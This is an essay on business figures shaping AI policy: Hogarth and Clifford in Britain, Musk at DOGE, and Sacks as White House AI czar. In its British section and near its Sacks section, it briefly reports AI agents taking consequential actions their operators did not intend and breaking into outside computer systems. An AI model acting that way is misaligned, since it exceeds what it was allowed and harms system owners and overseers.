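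He kept his job at Plural but withdrew from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The rules still allowed him a passive minority interest in such companies through a collective fund. The register leaves out the names of holdings that officials judged irrelevant, so the public has to trust their judgment about the scope. Even so, it shows far more about his holdings than Americans could learn about Schmidt's.

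Members of the House of Lords pressed the government about Hogarth's investments in 2023. On 19 October, four months after he had started, the department's most senior civil servant, Sarah Munby, replied to Baroness Stowell, the chair of the Lords communications committee. Munby (2023) wrote that she and Hogarth had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail and were "putting in place" a remedy for each. In a February 2024 report on large language models, the committee praised business people who take a financial loss to serve in government, but warned that perceived conflicts of interest could undermine confidence in the government's AI work. It called for a public statement within six months of each such appointment to confirm that the remedies were complete.

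The same committee criticised the government for focusing too much on "apocalyptic concerns", and Stowell warned that Britain could miss "a potential AI goldrush", as ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reported. The committee also feared that a few companies would dominate the market, an outcome that critics of regulatory capture expect when industry figures help write safety policy.

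There is little sign of capture in favour of the large developers in Hogarth's case. He had publicly argued for slowing down companies in which he held shares, and he gave up his gains to take the post. Officials also made him sell his shares in firms that sell safety tools, presumably because a government drive for safety would have helped those firms.

### Clifford's action plan

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister. Within weeks the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Clifford for a plan to use AI to raise economic growth. The government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 and said it would take forward all 50 of its recommendations.

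Clifford grouped the recommendations under three aims: laying the foundations for AI, using it across public services and the economy, and building British AI companies. He proposed a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing power for research by 2030, "AI growth zones" where data centres would get faster planning permission and power connections, and a national library of public data. He also wanted a new unit to back British developers at the frontier, and copyright rules that would make it easier to train models on existing works. On safety, he advised the government to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute.

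Starmer then made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities. Clifford left the post in the summer of 2025, citing family reasons. That September he said Britain risked a "long, slow death" of its economic engines if it adopted AI more slowly than its competitors (Prescott and Saunders, 2025, *Britain ‘complacent’ on AI take-up*).

Clifford worked on catastrophic risk for Sunak and on growth for Starmer. Since the adviser was the same, the change of government explains this shift better than his influence does. The comparison is imperfect because Clifford had always wanted more British AI companies and may have preferred the second job. The turn to growth also had support in both parties. The Conservatives had wanted "sovereign" models in spring 2023, before the taskforce shifted its focus to safety.

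His influence shows in the government's spending. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised. The following June it put £2 billion behind the action plan and revived a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Treasury, which was looking for savings, would have had less reason to reverse course if Starmer had not publicly adopted the plan. The government's later progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, listed up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and a new team to speed up the growth zones, so funding continued after the plan's author had left office. Results came more slowly. In July 2026 Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that some data centres still faced 15-year waits for a grid connection, and that London had 80% of the country's operating capacity.

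Clifford's business interests raised a broader question than Hogarth's. The plan asked the government to fund AI start-ups, buy from them and give them access to computing power, and Entrepreneur First invests in such companies. As with Schmidt's commission, the benefits would go to a whole industry, so staying out of decisions about particular companies would not have helped much.

Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly to weaker copyright rules in 2025. The government had opened a consultation on weakening the rules in December 2024, a month before the plan came out, so Clifford was at most one of several people pressing for the change.

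### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. The government also set up a team on criminal misuse. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift away from making AI reliable and ethical. When an official with an intelligence background became interim director that October, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a step toward security and defence and away from safety.

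The institute dropped some topics, but few of them concerned long-term AI risk. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth, still its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, the work he had called for in his essay. The new name mostly served to present the same work as national security to a more growth-minded government and a Trump administration hostile to the word "safety".

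The institute's budget also grew through the change of government. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) puts its public funding at £360 million and its staff at roughly 100. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which profiles one of the institute's senior staff, reports that it grew from dozens to hundreds of people in two years, though the two sources may be counting different groups. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

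The AI Security Institute is the best evidence that the appointments of 2023 had a lasting effect. Sunak would probably have created some safety body without Hogarth, given the summit and the mood that spring, but it might not have had enough technical skill to be useful. The New York Times reported that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and that they were the only government testers outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Hogarth's listed term as chair ended in December 2025, and the institute has kept recruiting from the same circle. Its new director from August 2026, Henry de Zoete, is a technology founder who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

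### No frontier AI bill by December 2026

Neither man's work led to a law on frontier AI. Sunak's government had decided in March 2023 to rely on existing regulators. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Starmer's first legislative programme repeated the aim that July, but no bill followed. The programme of May 2026 had no dedicated AI bill, only powers for companies to test new products under relaxed rules, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted.

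Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026, as AI agents were causing a series of security incidents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described several of them to Parliament on 7 September. He said that agents given a task had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend, and that the AI Security Institute was itself one of the organisations reporting such incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

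The same week, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to UnHerd (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies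 without permission risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. In the main British test case, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted there was no evidence that the model was trained in Britain. Narayan was also relying on copyright rules that Clifford's plan had proposed loosening.

Later in October Narayan took a firmer line, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

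On 18 November, MPs made the strongest case for a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The institute has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, learn of an incident, or be able to act if it disagrees with a developer about a model's safety. The White House had already barred it from the latest American models earlier in the year, and Narayan had to lobby to restore its access, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

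The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the powers the committee proposed, which include pausing high-risk training, blocking a model's release and suspending services. A British regulator could enforce blocks and suspensions against companies that want British customers. It would have less control over training, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and train their models abroad.

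On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* names only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services and data centres but would not regulate the development of frontier models. Days later Narayan told Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*.

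Clifford had been out of government for more than a year by then. The summer's incidents explain most of this new attention, though Burnham learned of the danger partly from an institute that Hogarth had helped build.

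## Elon Musk in the US government, 2025

Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he joined the US government, and to a much larger audience than Ian Hogarth's. In 2014 he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared Google would control the technology, and in 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before a disaster forced them to. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he complained in a television interview the next year that people worried more about name-calling than about "whether AI will destroy humanity". He also signed the pause letter of March 2023.

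That same month he set up his own AI company, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. After that it was hard to separate his warnings from his business interests, because a pause would have given his new company time to catch up.

### Why people expected stricter AI standards

In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Musk wrote that supporting the bill was a "tough call". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

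Two months later Trump won the presidential election with Musk's help. In *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, Davies (2024) interviewed Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter. Tegmark said Musk's influence on Trump could lead to more AI safety standards. He hoped Musk would persuade Trump that a race with China to build artificial general intelligence was a "suicide race", because the winner would lose control of the result. According to Firstpost, Tegmark cited Musk's support for SB 1047 as evidence that he was still committed to regulation. Tegmark also had a reason to think well of Musk, who had given his institute $10 million in 2015.

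The prediction was reasonable at the time. Musk had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections and stayed close to Trump for weeks afterwards, which on Kingdon's account put him in a strong position to influence the agenda. Trump had no settled view on losing control of AI. He had said in early 2024 that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing around, though he was talking mostly about faked videos. Republicans tended to associate AI safety with President Biden, who had signed the main executive order on it, and they might have listened to Musk but not to a Democrat or an academic. Musk had also recently supported SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI's models and cost him money.

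There were also good reasons to doubt that Musk would bring about stricter AI regulation. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and experts interviewed by Fortune (2024) that November expected him to do so. One of them, the consultant Chloe Autio, said Musk would be competing with many other advisers. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) noted that conservatives who objected to "woke" AI and wanted fewer guardrails were also counting on Musk. By then, part of his own complaint about OpenAI was that its models had a liberal bias. Owen's *How will Trump 2.0 impact AI?*, a commentary for GZERO Media, predicted nearly the opposite of what Tegmark expected. Owen thought that Musk, whose job was to cut a third of the federal budget, would see AI as a cheap replacement for workers and would not want a new agency to regulate it.

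### Musk's authority and DOGE's work

Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025 with an executive order that renamed an existing White House technology unit. Two weeks later the White House confirmed that Musk was a special government employee, which allowed him to keep running Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. He filed his financial disclosure confidentially. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest, which left most of the judgment to him.

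Musk was formally a temporary adviser, but his team issued instructions to agency staff, and the government gave inconsistent accounts of his authority. In February a White House official told a court that Musk was a senior adviser who had no power to make decisions and did not run DOGE. Two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed it. In March a federal judge, Theodore Chuang, found that Musk had probably exercised the powers of an officer whom the president must formally appoint, in particular by closing the headquarters of the US Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid. An appeals court suspended the ruling.

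DOGE's staff went into dozens of agencies, where they cancelled contracts and grants, pushed employees to resign or retire, and obtained access to payment and personnel systems. Before he started, Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion. He later lowered the figure to $1 trillion, and by April to $150 billion. DOGE claimed $175 billion in savings on its website around the time he left, but reporters found large errors in its lists of cancelled contracts. Federal spending still rose in the 2025 fiscal year, because most of it goes to pensions, health care and interest, which DOGE barely touched.

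Musk had no formal part in writing the administration's national AI plan. On 23 January, Trump ordered his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks to write it.

### How DOGE used AI

Owen predicted more accurately than Tegmark how Musk's team would treat AI. The Washington Post reported in February that DOGE staff were feeding Education Department data, some of it sensitive, into AI software to find spending to cut. Managers at another agency gave staff a chatbot. When Musk's team told federal employees to email a list of what they had done that week, NBC News reported that DOGE planned to use a language model to help decide whose work was necessary.

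ProPublica described the best-documented case in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer, had written a program that asked a language model which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and the model got many of the values badly wrong, in some cases reading a $35,000 contract as worth $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said that people were supposed to check the output. The dangers here, bad software and too little checking, were ordinary and had little to do with loss of control. But DOGE was using AI in government decisions with less testing than Musk had wanted California to require of developers, though that requirement was for far more powerful models.

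In May, Reuters reported that DOGE staff were also spreading a customised version of Grok through the government. Ethics experts told Reuters that Musk could have broken the criminal conflict-of-interest law if he took part in choosing his own company's product, but Reuters did not report that he had taken part.

### Cuts to federal AI staff

The US AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models much as its British counterpart did, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2025 the administration was preparing to dismiss probationary workers across the government, who are easier to fire and are mostly in their first year or two in a job. Many of the institute's staff were probationary because NIST had opened it only in late 2023.

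Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST's probationary staff expected to lose their jobs imminently, leaving the safety institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) wrote the next day that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees could go, linked the plan to DOGE, and called the institute "effectively done for". Lawfare put the number of planned dismissals at 497.

The actual cut was much smaller than the February reports suggested. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in early March, 42 of them in the offices that handled chip subsidies, and none of the 73 were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Many later accounts of DOGE "gutting" the safety institute seem to rely on those earlier reports.

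The institute still lost ground. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In March, Wired reported that NIST had told the institute's outside research partners to drop "AI safety" from their aims and add the reduction of "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce officials made the decision to rename it, and a new administration hostile to Biden's AI policy would probably have made most of these changes without Musk.

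DOGE's methods probably harmed AI hiring elsewhere in government. Under Biden, a task force had planned to recruit more than 500 AI and technology specialists between September 2024 and September 2025, and Lawfare reports that the government had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024. A purge of probationary staff would hit such new recruits first. It may also have made other specialists less willing to apply, though that is hard to measure. Musk brought in a few dozen young engineers, but the cuts drove out more people with similar skills, whereas supporters of these appointments expect executives to bring the government more technical knowledge.

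### Did Musk raise AI risk while in office?

Musk mentioned AI risk in public. On 13 February he told a conference in Dubai by video that the United States should "delete entire agencies". AP News' *Elon Musk calls for the US to 'delete entire agencies'* (2025) described the speech as interspersed with references to nuclear war and the possible dangers of AI. At the end of the month he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation". He did not attach any proposal to his remarks about AI.

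No public record shows Musk pressing for action on long-term AI risk inside the government. He did not publicly object when Trump repealed Biden's AI order, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. He also did not revive his earlier calls for a federal AI regulator. Journalists reported that his disputes with other officials were about budgets, staff, tariffs and visas.

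The record is incomplete because much of Musk's advice was private and the open-meeting rules for committees did not apply to it. The administration also argued that DOGE's records were outside the Freedom of Information Act, much as the government had argued for Schmidt's commission. In March a judge found that DOGE probably was covered, but in June the Supreme Court paused an order requiring DOGE to hand over evidence about how it worked. Even so, if Musk had argued hard for AI safety and lost, some trace would probably have appeared by now in the press or in his own posts, since he spoke publicly about his other defeats.

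Government work took up most of Musk's time in these months, and he spent the time he had left for AI mainly on competing in the industry. In February, xAI released a new model, Grok 3, and Musk led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's board refused. xAI also published a draft safety policy and promised a full version within three months, but it missed that deadline in May.

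### The Gulf data-centre deal

In May 2025 Trump toured three Gulf states with a group of American executives. On 22 May OpenAI and several partners announced that they would build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, an AI company controlled by a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates.

Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal* that Musk had worked hard to derail the deal unless it included xAI. According to their unnamed sources, he warned G42 officials on a call that Trump would never approve the plan without his company. A separate source gave CNBC a similar account, in the article that Newsio reposted, and said Musk's complaints had delayed the announcement by several days. In a statement to CNBC, Leavitt praised the agreement and did not mention the dispute. The deal went ahead without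 xAI.

Two news organisations had sources for this episode, so it probably happened roughly as they described. It would be the clearest case of Musk using his position in an AI matter, and he seems to have used it for his company. Conflict-of-interest law fits this kind of pressure poorly, because Musk was calling a foreign company as a businessman, although he also had an office in the White House. The episode also suggests that his influence had limits, since he told G42 what Trump would do and was wrong.

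Safety advocates had their own objections to building the largest data centres in the Gulf, mainly that the chips or models could end up in China. Neither article suggests that Musk raised these objections.

### Why he left

Musk announced his departure on 28 May, saying that his scheduled time as a special government employee was ending, and Trump held a farewell in the Oval Office two days later. If Musk had worked every day since the inauguration, he would have reached the role's 130-day limit on 29 May. But according to Fortune, he told reporters at the end of April that he had worked on DOGE seven days a week in the first months, sometimes sleeping in the Lincoln Bedroom, and was cutting back to one or two days a week. On those figures he had at least 20 days left, enough to last until about August. The limit gave him a respectable date for leaving, but he could have stayed longer.

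Tesla's troubles better explain why Musk cut back his government work. The company delivered 13% fewer cars in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and its profit fell by 71%. Tariffs and a changeover to a new version of its best-selling car were partly responsible, as were boycotts, protests at showrooms and attacks on cars by people angry about DOGE. When Tesla published these results on 22 April, Musk told investors that he would spend far less time on government from May. On the day he announced his exit, a group of pension investors asked Tesla's board to require him to work at the company at least 40 hours a week.

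Musk's other companies also needed his attention. After his social network, X, had a long outage in late May, he wrote that he was "back to spending 24/7" at work, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Returns to 24/7 Grind & Prioritizes X, xAI, Tesla, SpaceX* (2025).

Musk and Trump finally quarrelled over Trump's main tax and spending bill. The version that the House passed would have added about $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Musk criticised the bill in a television interview released the day before he announced he was leaving. On 3 June he called it a "disgusting abomination", and on 5 June the two men fell out in public. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts and said Musk was angry about losing subsidies for electric cars. Musk endorsed a post calling for Trump's impeachment. Musk had already decided to leave his post,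 so the quarrel does not explain his departure, but it does explain why he lost his influence as an informal adviser for a time.

The same House bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, blocking any successor to SB 1047. Musk attacked the bill for its cost rather than the ban, even though he had left government and no longer had a relationship with Trump to protect. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with little help from Musk.

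### The beach and the tsunami

Less than two weeks after the quarrel, Musk spoke at AI Startup School, a free conference in San Francisco that the start-up investor Y Combinator held for 2,000 students and recent graduates on 16 and 17 June. The other speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and a White House adviser on AI, according to Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School*.

While talking about how large the economy might become if AI did not "kill us all," Musk turned to his time in Washington. He called it an interesting side quest, a video game term for an optional task outside the main story, and said he had to get back to the main quest of building technology. In the comparison that people have quoted most, he said fixing the government was like cleaning up a beach covered in needles and rubbish when a thousand-foot tsunami of AI was about to hit, so the cleaning would not matter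 much. The comparison is in Y Combinator's video of the talk, but Roger's Note's *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025), a Chinese translation of nearly the whole talk, leaves it out.

Some of Musk's remarks were about how to use his own time. He said he likes building things and thinks he is good at it, and he complained that politics has too much noise, whereas nobody can fool mathematics and physics. Someone who believes this, and who thinks AI will soon matter more than anything else, has good reason to leave a budget-cutting job for an AI company, even if cutting waste would be very useful work for someone else.

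The comparison also implies that reforming government matters little because AI is about to change everything. This is a much stronger claim, and Musk offered little support for it in the talk. It depends on how soon the change comes. He said digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive that year or "for sure" the next. If it takes ten or twenty years, a government that collects taxes competently and can hire specialists is worth having in the meantime. It may be worth having even on Musk's schedule, because somebody has to test the models and respond when they cause damage. Some of the staff DOGE was dismissing might have done that work.

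The tsunami in Musk's remark stood for AI's effects in general, good and bad. He advised the audience to build AI themselves and make it truthful, which he called the most important thing for safety. He did not say that everyday politics had distracted governments from AI risk, or suggest that officials should drop their everyday work to build defenses against AI.

Musk still believed AI was dangerous, and in the same talk he put the chance of annihilation at 10% to 20%. He said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots for years because he did not want to make the Terminator films come true, but then decided that others would build them anyway and he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Podex's *Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, and How to Be Useful ft. Elon Musk* interprets this as an argument that people who worry about a technology should be involved in building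 it. That may be right, but nearly every frontier developer can make the same argument, and it does not help a government decide what to do.

Musk's June talk is weak evidence about why he left government. He had previously cited the end of his appointment, the needs of Tesla and the outage at X. He gave the coming AI "tsunami" as a reason only after he was back at work in an AI company and speaking to people he hoped to recruit. He may well have believed it, but it was also a flattering account of an exit that followed a fall in Tesla's profits.

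### What Musk did next

Musk returned to politics within three weeks. On 5 July, the day after Trump signed the budget bill, he announced a new political party, the America Party, whose main cause was the national debt. This suggests he thought fixing the government mattered. He dropped the plan over the summer, and in 2026 he was donating to Republican campaigns again.

In July, xAI's chatbot Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, many of which the company had to remove. Fortune (2025) judged that Musk had put speed before safety in his hurry to overtake OpenAI. He launched a new version of Grok that same week, and said that AI would most likely turn out well but that the prospect was a little terrifying. Days later, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Musk had not entirely given up on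 regulation, as xAI agreed at the end of July to follow the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, though it rejected the rest. But when Tegmark's institute published a statement in October calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, Musk was not among the prominent people who signed it.

After Musk left DOGE, he continued to warn about AI risk but did not campaign for rules as much as he had in 2023 and 2024. The change therefore probably had more to do with xAI and his alliance with a president who opposed regulation than with his workload at DOGE. xAI cannot be the whole explanation, because he supported SB 1047 more than a year after founding the company.

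By September Musk had a different account of how AI and the budget were connected. In The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), an interview transcript, he called Washington "a hell of a side quest" and the government "basically unfixable", and praised David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, for staying on. He argued that interest on the national debt already exceeded the defence budget and that only AI and robots could pay the debt down. In June he had said that AI made cutting waste unimportant, but now he said it was the only way to achieve what the cuts were for. He repeated the point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, saying the country was certain to go bankrupt without AI and robots. Both arguments favoured building AI as fast as possible. His forecast had also slipped a little, and he now said AI smarter than any single human might arrive "as soon as next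 year".

The government closed DOGE in November 2025, about eight months before its planned end. In December Musk told Katie Miller, a former DOGE aide who was interviewing him for her podcast, that it was only "somewhat successful" and that he would not do it again. Fortune (2025) reported that he still defended the effort but regretted how hard it was to change the government quickly and how much his businesses had suffered. He said he should have worked on his companies instead. His regret fits his decision to cut his hours at DOGE in April, when Tesla published its results, better than the talk in June.

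## David Sacks as White House adviser on AI, 2024 to 2026

David Sacks was in the White House to shape AI policy, whereas Elon Musk's government job had little to do with AI. Sacks is a venture capitalist who helped run PayPal in its early years, co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and co-hosts All-In, a podcast about technology and politics. In 2024 he raised money for Donald Trump's campaign, partly at an event in his San Francisco home, and he was close to JD Vance, the future vice president.

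On 5 December 2024 Trump announced that Sacks would be his "AI and crypto czar", a new post. Trump said Sacks would guide policy in both fields, work on a legal framework for cryptocurrency and lead PCAST (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. Four days after the announcement, NYU Stern's *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) described the appointment as another opportunity for private business interests to benefit from government authority.

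### How a 130-day post lasted 14 months

Sacks wanted a part-time post. That December he wrote on X that he would spend half his time in Washington guiding policy and half in Silicon Valley. Half of a year's roughly 260 weekdays is about 130, the limit for his kind of post. Press reports at the time said the role had shrunk because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or become a full-time employee. His status allowed him to remain a partner at Craft and keep drawing pay from the firm.

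Sacks started work around the inauguration on 20 January 2025. On 26 March 2026 he announced that he had used up his allotted time, Bose of Reuters reported. According to Craft, he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit. The White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as czar. At about two days a week, 130 days would last 14 months.

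Eight Democratic and independent lawmakers doubted this arithmetic in a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2025) released in September 2025. They calculated that if Sacks had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. They also cited a report in which a White House colleague said Sacks had "no intention of leaving". They asked him to list the days he had worked and to say whether he had taken meetings or answered official e-mails while in California.

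The question about e-mails was relevant because real work Sacks did from California would have counted toward the limit on days served. But exceeding the limit would not by itself have ended his special status that year. The lawmakers wrote that the number of days he had served was not public. Without it, nobody outside the White House can tell whether he worked two days a week or many more.

### What Sacks argued

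Sacks thought the government should remove obstacles to building AI and that the main danger was losing to China. In June 2026 he estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead and said it could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

On his podcast in May 2025, Sacks called loss of control over a superintelligence and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were exaggerating them beyond the evidence. He thought some of them had an agenda. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". These quotations come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that sides with him.

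Sacks makes George Stigler's classic argument about regulatory capture. If every new model needs government approval, the largest developers can pay for lawyers and wait out the delay, but start-ups cannot. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator that he said the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

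The argument is strongest against a general licensing system and weaker against laws that apply only to the largest developers. California passed such a law in September 2025, and its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Big companies also disagree about regulation. OpenAI and Google spent much of 2025 lobbying alongside Sacks to override state laws, so it is hard to argue that the largest companies as a group wanted stricter rules.

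His claim about the lack of evidence also became weaker. In September 2026 he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". By then AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, which they had not done when he first made the argument. These incidents do not prove that a superintelligence would escape control, but they are the kind of evidence he had said was missing.

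In a clip that his supporters circulated in December 2026, Sacks said his biggest fear was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a being "free to reject the instructions of humans". He had Anthropic in mind. He accepted that loss of control could be a real danger, but he blamed the safety-minded developer for it and did not want a regulator to deal with it.

### The AI Action Plan

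In an order of 23 January 2025, Trump told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and gave them 180 days to write the AI plan. The White House published the 23-page plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the plan's named authors were Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office; Sacks; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser.

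The White House's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, a passage that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from the think tank's researchers. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists its three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and chip factories, and much more use of AI by federal agencies, especially the Pentagon.

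The AI Action Plan is not binding. *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes its contents as recommended actions for agencies to consider. Alongside the plan, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind agencies. They restrict federal purchases of AI models that officials consider "biased", speed up permits for data centres, and set up a programme to promote exports of American AI systems.

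It is hard to tell how much of the plan was Sacks's own. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House science office, described months of collaboration across the government. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who worked with Sacks, also played a central part. The companies had sent in requests that spring, and OpenAI's included relief from state laws. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's AI order, so any Trump appointee would probably have produced a deregulatory plan. Sacks's influence is easier to see in the two disputes over chips and state laws, where the administration's position was not settled in advance.

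### Chip exports

The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and, in its last days, drafted limits on sales to most other countries. Sacks wanted to sell more chips abroad. He argued that if the world ran its AI on American chips, the United States would set the standards, and that strict controls would let Huawei, China's leading chip designer, take the market.

The administration dropped Biden's limits on chip exports to other countries in May 2025, during Trump's tour of the Gulf. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which is critical of corporate influence on government, reports that Sacks negotiated a deal that month to let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips. According to the profile, the man who controls the Emirates' sovereign wealth fund had put $2 billion into the Trump family's cryptocurrency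 company a few weeks earlier. The profile offers no evidence that the deal and the investment were conditions of each other.

In September 2025 Sacks urged senators to remove new chip restrictions from the annual defence bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The provision would have made American chipmakers serve domestic customers before selling to China. Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, also opposed it, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump and Congress in person. In December Congress left the provision out of the bill. The same week, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a share of the revenue. The Revolving Door Project calls Sacks instrumental in opening these sales. Huang had at least as much access to Trump and a much larger stake, so Sacks was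 probably one of two main advocates for the sales.

This policy fits awkwardly with treating China as the main danger. Many people who hold that view, including Republicans in Congress, want tighter controls because America's advantage is greatest in chips. If Sacks was right that the lead is only six to nine months, the chips matter even more. He argued that the United States gains more if China depends on American chips than if China is short of them. The argument was unsettled as of July 2026 because the Chinese government had stopped its companies from buying the chips, possibly because it also saw dependence as a risk.

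### The fight over state AI laws

In spring 2025 Sacks supported the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that House Republicans had put into Trump's tax and spending bill. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also supported it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. On 1 July, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to remove it.

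Sacks kept trying to limit state AI laws. The Action Plan, which he co-wrote, recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send discretionary money. In November, Republican leaders considered adding a ban on such laws to the defence bill, and news organisations obtained a draft executive order against them. The White House put the draft aside, and Congress again left the ban out.

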